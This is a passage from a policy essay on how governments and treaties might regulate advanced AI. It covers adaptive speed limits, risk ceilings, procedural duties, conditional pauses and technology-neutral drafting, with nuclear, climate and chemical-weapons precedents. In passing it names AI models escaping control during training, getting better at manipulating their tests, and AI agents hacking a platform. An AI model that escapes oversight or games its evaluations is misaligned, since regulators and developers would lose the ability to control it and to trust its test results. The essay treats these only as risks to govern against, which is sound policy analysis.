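The first of their two theorems is that no other rule guarantees society a better result in the worst case, however the company learns and however much it likes risk. If the company goes up to the cap, society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If it stops short, it either has seen something worrying or is keeping its options open in case it does. Because the company is so fond of risk, its decision to be cautious is good for society too.

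A regulator might announce a penalty and then want to drop it after the company has scaled up, and a company that expects this can exploit it. The second theorem shows that if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that gives the best worst-case guarantee and that the regulator never has a reason to abandon.

Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limit should be, who should set it or how to enforce it. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because continued scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. They wrote this in early June 2026, before AI agents hacked Hugging Face that summer.

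### A ceiling on risk and a limit on delay

A delay can also give researchers time to make a technology safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator who promises that the risk of people irreversibly losing control of AI will never exceed a monthly ceiling, and that no advance will arrive more than a year late, so that a rival can't take the lead. Whether anyone can keep both promises depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, and the regulator has to write the rule before knowing this.

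Gan takes most of the numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, developers take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually every mental task, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times.

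With every chip used for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, and all of them together take about 17 months. The deadline is 30 months, which is the original 18 plus a year's delay. If safety research is only half as productive as the example assumes, the halvings take about 34 months, and no rule can complete them by the deadline.

Gan examines a policy of spending the first year entirely on safety research and then following the original development path a year late. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, so after that year the developer has four times as much and can do the original research with an eighth of it instead of half. The rest can still be used for safety research.

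If safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed, this version of the policy meets both commitments. At exactly 69%, the risk of catastrophe is 8%. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

A pause usually does more good early, when the existing model is not very dangerous and research can still reduce the danger to come, which is most of the total. In the basic version, where safety research continues with its usual share of computing power, a pause that begins after about month 16 increases the risk because people are exposed to a very dangerous model throughout the pause.

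Waiting before pausing can be better if more advanced models make safety research much more productive and early findings lose much of their value. If productivity triples over the period and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start a year-long pause is about month nine. Even then, waiting lowers risk by only about three percentage points compared with pausing at once.

These numbers follow from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. METR's reviewers could not settle whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own warning threshold, so a regulator would struggle to enforce a ceiling stated as a percentage per month.

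### One regulator, or many governments

| Model | Where knowledge comes from | Whether people can reverse adoption or scaling | Who decides on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time | Only in some sectors | One planner, who can adjust at any time |
| Gans | Use | Yes in one version, no in the other | One planner, who can adjust after the first period |
| Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) | A limited trial | Yes | One regulator, who decides again after the trial |
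| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Time and use | No | One regulator, who keeps adjusting |
| Gan | Safety research, of unknown productivity | No, but development can pause | One regulator, who fixes the rule in advance |

Most of these models have a single decision-maker who can change the rule freely, which amounts to setting r at 1. A treaty may have no such decision-maker. If every member must agree to change a speed limit, it will probably stay at its initial level, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorems do not cover a limit that can't adapt. Negotiators could come closer to the model by letting a small body change the limit, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft does with its compute thresholds, but powerful countries have usually resisted that kind of authority.

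Slow collective decisions also weaken the case for learning by doing. If governments in Gans's reversible example discover the harm but have only an even chance of agreeing to stop it, full adoption is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is below 31%, down from 40%. Critics of treaties who want to let AI spread and correct problems later therefore also depend on governments being able to act together, at least when the harm crosses borders.

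Gan's regulator is more like a treaty conference, because it commits to a rule before knowing the most important fact. But Gan assumes that the developer obeys, and models the rival only as a limit on delay. Guerreiro and colleagues mention a 2026 paper by Lian and Schaab that does study countries regulating AI in competition with one another.

If a harm is local and reversible, several governments can learn in ways that a single one can't, because one country can adopt AI quickly while others watch. But each government then has a reason to let another take the risk, since the knowledge benefits everyone. Governments also learn by regulating, since nobody finds out how companies will respond to a threshold until some government enforces one.

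### When nobody knows the probability

All these models start from a probability of harm, or a belief that plays the same part. Even Koh and Sanguanmoo's worst-case guarantee, which covers every way the company might learn, takes the initial chance of danger as given. For advanced AI, that chance is one of the main things in dispute.

Gan compares three kinds of estimate. The AI Futures Project's example has a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. In 2022, Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25%. Surveys of AI researchers have produced medians of 5 to 10%. The estimates cover different events and periods, which explains part of the gap, but much of it is probably real disagreement.

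In the two-period illustration, it is sometimes possible to decide without a precise estimate of p, the probability of danger. If a rule is hard to revise but stops all the harm, someone who puts p anywhere between 20 and 70% should act, and doesn't need to narrow the range. If the rule stops only half the harm, the break-even point is 47%, which falls inside that range, so the same person can't decide without a better estimate. Governments that doubt every estimate of p may therefore do better to work on improving the rule and making it easier to revise, since they can influence both.

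Another response is to ignore the probability and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the case where the rule is hard to revise, an effective but unneeded rule causes an average loss of 1.8, whereas waiting causes a loss of 11 if the technology is dangerous, so this method favours acting. It would do so even if the chance of danger were one in a million, and it would justify restricting any technology for which somebody could describe a large enough disaster. But a rule can also lead to disaster, for example if it stops researchers from finding a treatment during a pandemic. Deciding which disasters to take seriously still requires judging how likely they are.

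### Harm that ends all later choice

In the illustration, governments suffer the first period's harm, learn from it and try again. If the harm is human extinction or a permanent loss of control, as Miotti fears, they cannot try again, and q no longer matters. With harms like these, governments can learn by doing only if smaller accidents warn them in time.

Suppose a dangerous technology has a one in ten chance of causing such a catastrophe while governments wait, and call the loss X. With p at 0.1, waiting adds X/100 to the expected loss. Suppose also that an effective rule, if unneeded, would stay in force for 59 years, as long as cannabis stayed in the strictest drug schedule. If each period is a year, the expected loss from acting is about 53 times the yearly loss from an unneeded rule. Acting is better once X is above roughly 5,300 times that yearly loss. Anyone who counts the whole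 human future will put X far higher.

This argument holds only if the rule prevents the catastrophe. If dangerous models can stay below the treaty's compute threshold, governments bear the burden of the rule and still face the risk. The argument also assumes that people can eventually repeal the rule. A worldwide ban that nobody could lift would permanently deprive humanity of AI's benefits, although people would still be alive to look for a way out of it.

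Even low monthly risks add up quickly. The AI Futures Project suggests, as an example, capping existential risk at 1% per company per month. Three companies at that limit for a year would together create about a 30% chance of catastrophe. A limit that negotiators might accept as strict could therefore be far too loose for a rule meant to last years.

How much risk is worth taking for faster growth also depends on values, so governments that agree on every fact about AI could still disagree about it. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a model by the economist Charles Jones in which AI speeds up growth but might kill everyone. Whether people should use the AI depends heavily on how averse they are to risk and on whether more wealth would keep improving their lives without limit.

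## Rules about process as a hedge against wrong rules

Governments that can't agree on a limit for AI can still agree that somebody has to look for the danger. A procedural obligation is a duty to follow a process, such as assessing or reporting risk, with no outcome or limit prescribed. A substantive obligation is a duty to reach or respect a stated outcome or limit. A treaty could state the same concern about biological weapons either way:

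- **Substantive:** Each country shall prevent the release of any AI model that raises a novice's chance of making a listed virus by more than 5 percentage points.
- **Procedural:** Each country shall require developers to assess, before release and every six months afterwards, how far a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and to report their methods and results to a national authority.

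Governments have to know which viruses matter, how to measure a novice's chances and why the limit should be 5 points before they can write the substantive version. They can write the procedural version if they only suspect that AI might help and that developers are able to investigate. If researchers invent a better test next year, developers can use it without a treaty amendment. If the worry proves groundless, the main loss is staff time, so by Collingridge's standard the mistake does little damage.

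The weakness of the procedural rule is that it requires developers to do the assessment but not to act on the result. A developer can find that its model would greatly help a terrorist, report this and release the model anyway without breaking the rule.

### Making companies plan

Domestic regulators have long used management-based rules, which make a company plan how it will protect the public and often make it carry out the plan. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish these from technology-based rules, which prescribe equipment or methods, and performance-based rules, which prescribe results.

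American meat inspectors, for example, used to rely on sight and smell to check carcasses, which does not reveal bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat plants to identify the hazards at each stage of processing, choose the points where they could control those hazards, and set and monitor their own limit at each point. Inspectors check the plants' plans and records.

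In Coglianese and Lazer's analysis, the best type of rule depends mainly on whether regulators can measure the harm and how much companies resemble one another:

| | Companies are similar and their methods are stable | Companies differ or their methods keep changing |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators can measure the harm cheaply | Technology-based or performance-based | Performance-based |
| Regulators cannot measure the harm cheaply | Technology-based | Management-based |

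Advanced AI fits the bottom right of the table because training methods change quickly and nobody can measure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe. But a management-based rule also needs penalties that make companies plan seriously and carry out their plans.

Suppose a safety plan costs a developer $1 million to write and $50 million to carry out, because it delays a release. If the expected penalty is $5 million for having no plan and nothing for ignoring one, the developer writes a plan and ignores it. If regulators add a $20 million penalty for ignoring a plan, the developer doesn't write one, because writing and ignoring it would now cost $21 million, compared with $5 million for having no plan. The developer carries out the plan only if the penalty exceeds $50 million for ignoring it and $51 million for not having one. The developer might also write an undemanding plan, and regulators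 who know less than the developer would struggle to object.

### Learning from one another's reports

Regulators can also use companies' reports to improve the rules. Sabel, Fung and Karkkainen's *Beyond Backyard Environmentalism* describes a "rolling-rule regime" in which local bodies set their own environmental targets and report the results, and regulators use the reports to revise minimum standards.

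In 2014, Gráinne de Búrca, Robert Keohane and Charles Sabel described a similar arrangement between countries, which they called global experimentalist governance. Governments agree on a broad goal, pursue it in their own ways, review one another's results and revise the goal or the methods. Their main example was the Montreal Protocol, whose members rely on expert panels that include many industry specialists to learn which chemicals have workable substitutes.

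This approach suits problems where governments share a basic aim but cannot write or police complete rules in advance, and where they need cooperation from companies and other outsiders who have the relevant knowledge. It works better when staying out puts a country at a disadvantage, as under the Montreal Protocol, which restricts trade with non-members.

The aims of the United States and China may overlap enough for them to agree on rules about process. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) expects them to keep disagreeing about surveillance and military use, but notes that neither would benefit from losing control of its AI systems. So far, though, a country loses little by staying out of an AI agreement.

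### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), consists largely of procedural duties. Article 16 requires each country to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must apply throughout a system's life and include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before first use. The article sets no compute threshold and specifies no particular test. Countries must consider whether to ban some uses, but each decides for itself.

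In the explanatory report to its AI convention, the Council of Europe (2024) reasons that governments are best placed to choose rules for their own circumstances. They may rely on existing laws and, for companies not acting on behalf of a public authority, may even use voluntary measures. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to these companies, whereas Ukraine has opted for "other appropriate measures".

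The convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to AI that protects their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a very dangerous model before most of the duties applied, and Barnett rates building such a model as almost impossible to reverse.

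Each country must report on its measures within two years of joining and periodically after that. It must also have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance, but no international inspectors check its work.

These flexible duties have not led to quick ratification. As of late October 2026, only the EU had ratified the Council of Europe convention. No EU country had signed separately, so the three ratifications it needs from Council of Europe members will probably come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland or Britain. China did not take part in the negotiations and can join only after the convention takes effect, if it is invited and every party consents.

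### Peer review of reactors and climate targets

The Convention on Nuclear Safety relies on procedural duties. Governments adopted it in 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl accident, and committed themselves to general safety principles instead of detailed standards. About every three years, each member reports on its civilian nuclear power plants. Other members send written questions and discuss the report at a meeting in Vienna, but they cannot impose penalties.

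Some of the convention's duties are more definite, but peer review has not always ensured that members fulfill them. Members must effectively separate their nuclear regulator from bodies that promote nuclear power. Japan was a member from the start, yet through four rounds of review its regulator remained part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan separated them in 2012, the year after the Fukushima accident.

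Under the convention, members should also shut down plants they cannot make safe, but they may consider energy needs and economic effects when deciding how soon. Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia closed several Soviet-designed reactors in the 2000s mainly because the EU made closure a condition of membership.

After the Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require upgrades to existing plants. The treaty's members could not agree on the amendment and issued a non-binding declaration in 2015 instead. A treaty that begins with light obligations may therefore be hard to make stricter, even after a disaster.

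The Paris Agreement requires each member to submit a new climate target every five years and to take domestic measures towards it. Members report on their progress every two years and, since 2023, review their collective progress every five. They are legally required to submit a target but not to meet it, which helped the agreement attract nearly every country, including China, which had no target under Kyoto.

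When countries adopted the Paris Agreement, the UN Environment Programme projected 3–3.5°C of warming this century. It now projects about 2.8°C under current policies. Cheaper solar and wind power explain part of the fall, so it is hard to say how much the reporting cycle contributed. Many countries also neglect their procedural duties. Only about 13 of the agreement's 195 members submitted their new targets by the February 2025 deadline.

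### Do procedural duties change behaviour?

Better evidence comes from American factories. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* reports the results of four studies presented at a Harvard conference in the mid-2000s.

In the early 1990s, 14 American states began requiring factories to plan how they would use fewer toxic chemicals. Lori Snyder Bennear found that these factories cut toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable factories elsewhere. Massachusetts, at least, did not require companies to carry out their plans or publish them. Planning probably helped because managers found savings they would not otherwise have looked for.

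That explanation is less encouraging for AI. A factory that wastes less of a chemical saves money, but a developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model may have to delay a profitable release.

The other three studies found weaker or less clear effects. Richard Andrews and colleagues surveyed 3,200 manufacturing sites. Sites that had adopted an environmental management system because a customer required it reported better energy use, more recycling and fewer spills than sites without one, but did not differ significantly on other measures. More than 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary federal programme, but many of their improvements came before it started. The water in Boston's Charles River became much cleaner after the Environmental Protection Agency set a public goal, but the agency had also stepped up enforcement.

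Coglianese and Nash conclude that such strategies deserve more use but should not be the mainstay of environmental protection. Many people at the conference thought the largest improvements required heavy investment, which companies would make only if regulators demanded particular technologies or results. Some warned that companies without enough incentive would follow the procedures without making a real effort.

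### Process rules can also be wrong

A rule about process still contains assumptions. A rule that requires an assessment before release is based on the assumption that the danger begins at release, which would be wrong for a model that escapes during training. If the rule also specifies which test to use, it can become hard to change, just as a safety standard can.

The timetable can also be wrong. At the pace the UN's scientific panel reported, the software tasks that AI agents can handle would become roughly 35 to 500 times longer in three years, the length of the nuclear convention's review cycle. On that schedule, governments would be reviewing reports on models that developers had long since replaced.

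The two-period illustration of when to act can show roughly what a procedural duty is worth. Suppose the duty costs a tenth as much as a limit and prevents a fifth of the harm, and governments can still impose a limit later. Then:

expected cost = (1 − p) × 0.1 × (2 − r) + p × 0.8 × H × (2 − q)

As before, p is the chance of danger (0.1), H is the harm per period (10), r is the chance of revising the rule, and q is the chance of still being able to control the technology later.

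| Situation | Waiting | Limit that stops all the harm | Limit that stops half the harm | Procedural duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule hard to revise, technology still controllable | 1.10 | 1.62 | 2.52 | 1.04 |
| Rule easy to revise, technology hard to control | 1.80 | 0.99 | 1.54 | 1.54 |

With these invented numbers, the procedural duty is narrowly the best choice in the first situation. Waiting becomes better if q falls from 0.9 to below about 0.83, which could happen if governments treat the assessments as a reason to put off a limit. In the second situation, the duty is much better than waiting but much worse than an effective limit, so someone who thinks AI will soon be beyond control has good reason to want more than assessments.

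### Adding limits later through protocols

Governments can start with a framework convention that sets procedural duties and general aims, then add limits through protocols, as they did for the ozone layer. The Council of Europe's AI convention allows for such protocols, which, unlike amendments, would not need every party's acceptance.

The wait for a protocol varies widely. The Montreal Protocol came two years after its parent convention. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention dates from 2003, but its first protocol, on illicit trade, did not take effect until 2018. The legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas have suggested that an AI framework convention should list its intended protocols from the start, with a timetable for negotiating them (reported in Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). That would put some pressure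 on governments but could not make them agree.

### Limits that wait for a warning sign

A conditional treaty contains a limit from the start, but the limit applies only once an agreed warning sign appears. This lets governments prepare without restricting AI that may prove harmless. They may also find it easier to agree on the limit before anyone knows whose company it will stop.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed such a treaty in Time in November 2024. Its signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would decide when that point had been reached.

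The fuller version by Scholefield and colleagues starts with a compute threshold, above which developers must undergo audits of their models, security and management. Institutes would examine each model during development, with access to its internal workings. If they found that the model posed an unacceptable risk, the developer's government would have to pause development.

This adds the power to stop a project, which procedural duties alone lack. Scholefield and colleagues leave the institutes to set the compute threshold and judge which risks are unacceptable. Earlier treaty proposals that their paper reviews put the threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold range. An institute can revise a threshold faster than a treaty conference can, but governments would be agreeing to a limit they had not seen.

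The article in Time suggests that developers could continue if they showed that the risk of losing control was below about 0.002% a year, which it gives as the accepted level for nuclear reactors. That is one chance in 50,000. To show this from experience alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 150,000 years of operation without an accident:

−ln(0.05) / 0.00002 ≈ 150,000

Nuclear engineers can estimate such small risks by combining the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but nobody has comparable figures for the ways an AI model might escape control.

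Wagman proposes that governments agree on earlier signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or getting better at manipulating its tests. These signs would trigger a slowdown or pause in specified development steps before the dangerous ability arrived. Early signs leave more time to act but are easier to dispute, as METR's reviewers found with Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

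Political pressure would make a dispute harder to resolve. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country. The officials best placed to trigger a pause would then work for the home government of the company that would have to stop.

The proposal is inconsistent about what happens when the evidence is unclear. It says institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which would stop a project whenever they were unsure. But it requires a pause only if they determine that the risk is unacceptable, which would let the project continue while they were unsure. Doubtful cases are likely to be common, so negotiators would have to choose between these rules before signing.

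## Technology-neutral and technology-specific drafting

Whether an AI treaty sets limits or procedures, it has to describe the AI it covers. Technology-neutral drafting words a rule by effects or functions, without naming a particular technique or device. Technology-specific drafting names one. Suppose governments want to stop the release of AI that could carry out serious cyberattacks. They could write the duty in three ways:

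- **By effect:** Each country shall prevent the release of any AI system likely to cause serious damage to another country's essential services.
- **By function:** Each country shall prevent the release of any AI system that can find and exploit flaws in computer networks without a person directing each step.
- **By technique:** Each country shall prevent the release of any transformer model that its developer has trained by reinforcement learning on hacking tasks. (A transformer is the neural network design behind most of today's chatbots.)

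| Situation | By effect | By function | By technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer gets the same ability from a new kind of network | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| An AI system shuts down a power grid by tricking staff out of their passwords | Covered | Probably not covered | Covered only if trained that way |
| A security firm's AI finds and tests flaws in its customers' networks | Open to argument | Covered, though useful | Covered if trained that way |
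| What an inspector has to establish | What users will probably do | What the system can do in a test | How the developer built it |

A rule that names a technique is the easiest kind to check, at least with access to the developer's records, but it is also the easiest to evade by changing the design. A rule that names an effect still covers a new design, but an inspector can't apply it without predicting how strangers will behave.

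### Arguments over neutral wording

Murder law is technology-neutral. As Bennett Moses's *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* points out, killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device, so legislators don't have to amend the law for each new weapon. Treaty negotiators have an extra reason to prefer neutral drafting. According to *Treaty Stasis*, states that reopen a treaty to fix one provision are likely to start renegotiating others, whereas a treaty of general principles can accommodate some change without being reopened.

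Dickinson (2026) argues that laws written for a particular new technology tend to be "bespoke but brittle" and to protect established companies. Dickinson would instead rely on the general principles that judges apply in common-law countries. This approach needs courts that hear many similar cases, but states have no comparable court for disputes about AI.

Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, argues that legislators should avoid naming technologies only to the extent that the resulting law lasts reasonably well and its requirements remain clear enough. The right balance depends partly on how turbulent the technology is and how urgently people need certainty. These considerations conflict for AI, because fast change favours open wording while developers planning expensive training runs want to know exactly what is legal.

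Reed (2007) points out in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* that people also mean different things by neutrality. A rule can avoid naming a technique and still treat techniques very unequally. For instance, a duty to withdraw a dangerous model within 24 hours names no technique, but only a company that runs the model on its own servers can obey it.

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, concludes that careful drafting can treat existing technologies fairly but can't make a law work for future ones. One reason is that a rule that names no technology may still depend on an assumption about technology that later stops being true. A 1986 American law let police obtain email without a warrant once a provider had stored it for more than 180 days. Storage was expensive then, so mail left that long looked abandoned. The rule mentioned no particular device, but it lost its justification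 when storage became cheap. Bennett Moses would therefore rely less on wording and more on agencies, courts and law reform bodies to keep the law up to date.

In *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), the law professor Paul Ohm argues that legislators should sometimes want a law to go out of date. American police could record the numbers a person dialled with much less justification than they needed to listen to the calls. In 2001 Congress reworded the law so that this power also covered internet communications. If a surveillance law names the telephone, police who want the same power over email have to ask legislators for it, who then have to consider whether the old balance between policing and privacy still makes sense.

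In *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence*, Cooper (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the same 1986 law and argues for technology-neutral rules, because forty years of change have left gaps and inconsistencies in it. That history weakens Ohm's argument, which depends on the legislature responding when a law becomes outdated. Treaty members usually act more slowly than Congress, so an outdated, narrow AI treaty might leave dangerous systems uncovered.

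### Lasers, submarines and cybercrime

One very specific treaty has nevertheless worked well. In October 1995, governments adopted a protocol against blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. A Chinese company was already marketing such a weapon, and the United States cancelled a similar project that month. The protocol bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness in people looking with the naked eye or ordinary glasses. It sets the threshold for blindness at vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes. More than 100 countries have joined, and blinding lasers have not become a normal weapon of war.

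The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. This narrow wording probably helped states agree to it, because armies could keep the lasers they already used for measuring distances and guiding bombs. The protocol doesn't cover lasers that only dazzle, or any other device that might blind people. It is also a poor template for rules on general-purpose AI, since developers rarely design such a system specifically for one harmful use.

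Other specific rules have become obsolete. In *Jurisprudential space junk*, Crootof uses the title phrase for laws that remain in force on paper but only clutter and confuse the law around them. A 1907 declaration against dropping explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature" fits the description. It was to last until the end of a third peace conference, but the First World War prevented that conference, so the declaration never expired. Britain and the United States are still formally parties, although both have since bombed cities from the air. Crootof warns that rules like this encourage people to think international law isn't really law.

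A rule about conduct can fail in the same way. In 1936 governments agreed that submarines had to follow the rule for surface warships, which could not normally sink a merchant ship until its crew was in a safe place. But the rule was suited to warships that had room for the crew and could approach at little risk. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States all sank merchant ships without warning. The Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Dönitz had broken the rule but did not base his sentence on those breaches, because the Allies had done much the same.

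The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime has lasted better. It defines a computer system as any device, or group of connected devices, that processes data automatically under a program. This definition covers smartphones, although it was written years before modern ones went on sale. In 2012 and 2013, the committee of member countries issued guidance on how the existing offences applied to smartphones, networks of hijacked computers and other new methods, without having to amend the convention.

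Its members did add two protocols. The first, in 2003, covered racist material, on which the original negotiators had failed to agree. The second, opened for signature in 2022, covered evidence. The convention had relied mainly on police in one country asking the government of another for data, which works poorly when a cloud company stores data in several countries and moves it between them. Under the second protocol, police can ask a foreign company directly for a customer's identity. So the definitions of the crimes survived twenty years of change, but the enforcement procedures were written for data that stayed in one place and needed a new agreement.

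### The text on autonomous weapons

The laser protocol belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework treaty with five protocols on particular weapons. Many governments wanted a sixth on autonomous weapons when the members met in Geneva in November 2026. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the members decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia objected.

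On 21 November the conference gave an expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "instrument", and left open whether it will be binding. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that on the final night Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", so it was changed to "elaborate", and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed.

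Governments had found it easier to agree on a definition. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries accepted a text in September. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that together can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The text defines these systems by their function and names no kind of AI.

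Delegations argued over the wording for years. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records concern that including "identify" would narrow the definition, presumably because each extra verb adds a condition that a weapon has to meet. The expert group's draft of December 2025, *Rolling text*, required a "functionally integrated combination" of parts. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), that phrase would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The final wording is looser and might include sensors and software that only sometimes supply a weapon with data. The chair said the new phrase meant the same as the old one but avoided terms that delegations understood differently, which, if true, means they agreed on the wording without settling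 what it covers.

A second choice was to define systems by what they can do, whatever their main function or their designers' intent. The chair explained this before the group adopted the definition, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. Under this definition, a drone built mainly for surveillance could count if it could choose and kill a target by itself. The laser protocol's phrase "specifically designed" makes purpose the test instead. A capability test is harder to evade, since a manufacturer can't escape it by describing its product differently, but it also covers more equipment.

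A broad definition was easy to agree on because the text imposed no new duties. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created none. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supported the definition in the July draft but wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It also wanted to limit other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, a restriction that negotiators had removed from earlier drafts. The ICRC feared that without such additions the text would merely restate existing law.

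### How laws define AI

The OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system also named no technique. It described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". By 2023 the definition fitted poorly, because it didn't mention generated text or pictures and because a model can pick up objectives in training that nobody stated. In November 2023 the OECD's members added "content" to the list of outputs and changed the objectives to "explicit or implicit" ones. They also specified that an AI system "infers" from its input how to produce its output.

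The Council of Europe's AI convention copies the OECD's revised definition of an AI system almost word for word. The OECD can revise its definition again because it is part of a non-binding recommendation, but the treaty's copy will change only if every party accepts an amendment.

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act defined AI as software made with any of the techniques listed in an annex. The list covered machine learning, logic-based approaches and statistical approaches, and the Commission could update it by itself. Critics objected that "statistical approaches" would cover ordinary data analysis. Lawmakers eventually dropped the list and adopted a definition close to the OECD's.

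The draft EU AI Act's definition of AI covered general-purpose models, because its list of techniques included deep learning. Most of the draft's duties still did not apply to them, because the main text assumed that each system had a particular use. The Commission could not correct that assumption by updating the annexes. It could add new uses to the annex of high-risk uses, but only within eight areas such as education, employment and policing.

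Governments noticed the problem before ChatGPT came out. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the EU governments' negotiations, proposed that general-purpose systems should not fall under the AI Act merely because they could be put to a regulated use. By December 2022 the governments wanted some of the high-risk duties to apply to these systems, and in June 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate duties for the underlying models. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the models that November, but in December negotiators agreed on basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for those that pose systemic risk. If governments had put the 2021 structure into a treaty, they would have had to reopen the treaty's main text within two years.

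### What broad words leave undecided

The AI Act now defines a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality", which cannot be measured directly. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines to help developers decide whether they were covered. Under the guidelines' indicative criterion, a model counts if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission thus supplied a specific number that legislators had left out of the definition. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's courts have the final say on how to interpret the Act.

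A treaty may have no such interpreter, leaving each government to decide for itself what "serious damage" means. In *Structuring Techlaw*, Crootof and Ard warn that an overly broad law gives enforcers discretion they can use in self-serving or discriminatory ways. Under the effect-based wording, a government could find a rival's model dangerous and a similar domestic model safe, and inspectors would have no measurement to contradict it.

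Broad rules are also harder to comply with. According to *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015), a company can easily understand an order to install a certain component, but may have to guess which technology will achieve a required result. Small companies have the most trouble, so some neutral regulations give examples of technologies that comply. Companies then have a reason to choose those technologies even when a better one appears, much as they do with harmonised standards.

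Koops suggests combining abstract and concrete rules at different levels of legislation and evaluating them periodically. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, combines rules in a similar way. Its main text bans toxic chemicals intended for purposes the treaty does not permit, whatever their formula, while an annex lists particular chemicals for declaration and inspection. The Novichok nerve agent used in the 2018 attack in the English city of Salisbury was not listed in the annex, but the main text still prohibited its use as a weapon.

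Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention did not cover Novichok agents because the agents were not on its list of chemicals. A Soviet chemist had disclosed the Novichok programme in 1992, before governments signed the convention. Members first changed the list in November 2019, although they had always been able to do so through an easier procedure than amending the treaty itself. The convention's broad ban made the agents illegal without being listed, but it did not ensure that inspections were updated to cover them.

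An AI treaty could define its ban by function and put the tests and compute thresholds that trigger an inspection in an annex. Amending the annex would then change what inspectors looked at but not the ban, so countries might be less inclined to demand a veto over amendments. The treaty would need to say that models outside the annex can still violate the ban, or developers would treat the list as the whole rule. It would also need a fixed date for reviewing the annex. Otherwise, members might wait for an attack before updating it, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did before adding Novichok agents to its schedules.

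The chemical weapons ban can depend on purpose because the owner of a stock of chlorine is either treating water with it or preparing a weapon. This would be hard to reproduce for AI because everyone who downloads a published model can use it for their own purposes. Negotiators would probably have to ban a capability instead, as in the autonomous weapons text. Such a ban would also cover security firms that use AI to test their customers' networks, so negotiators would have to write an exemption for them that is specific enough that attackers could not claim it too.
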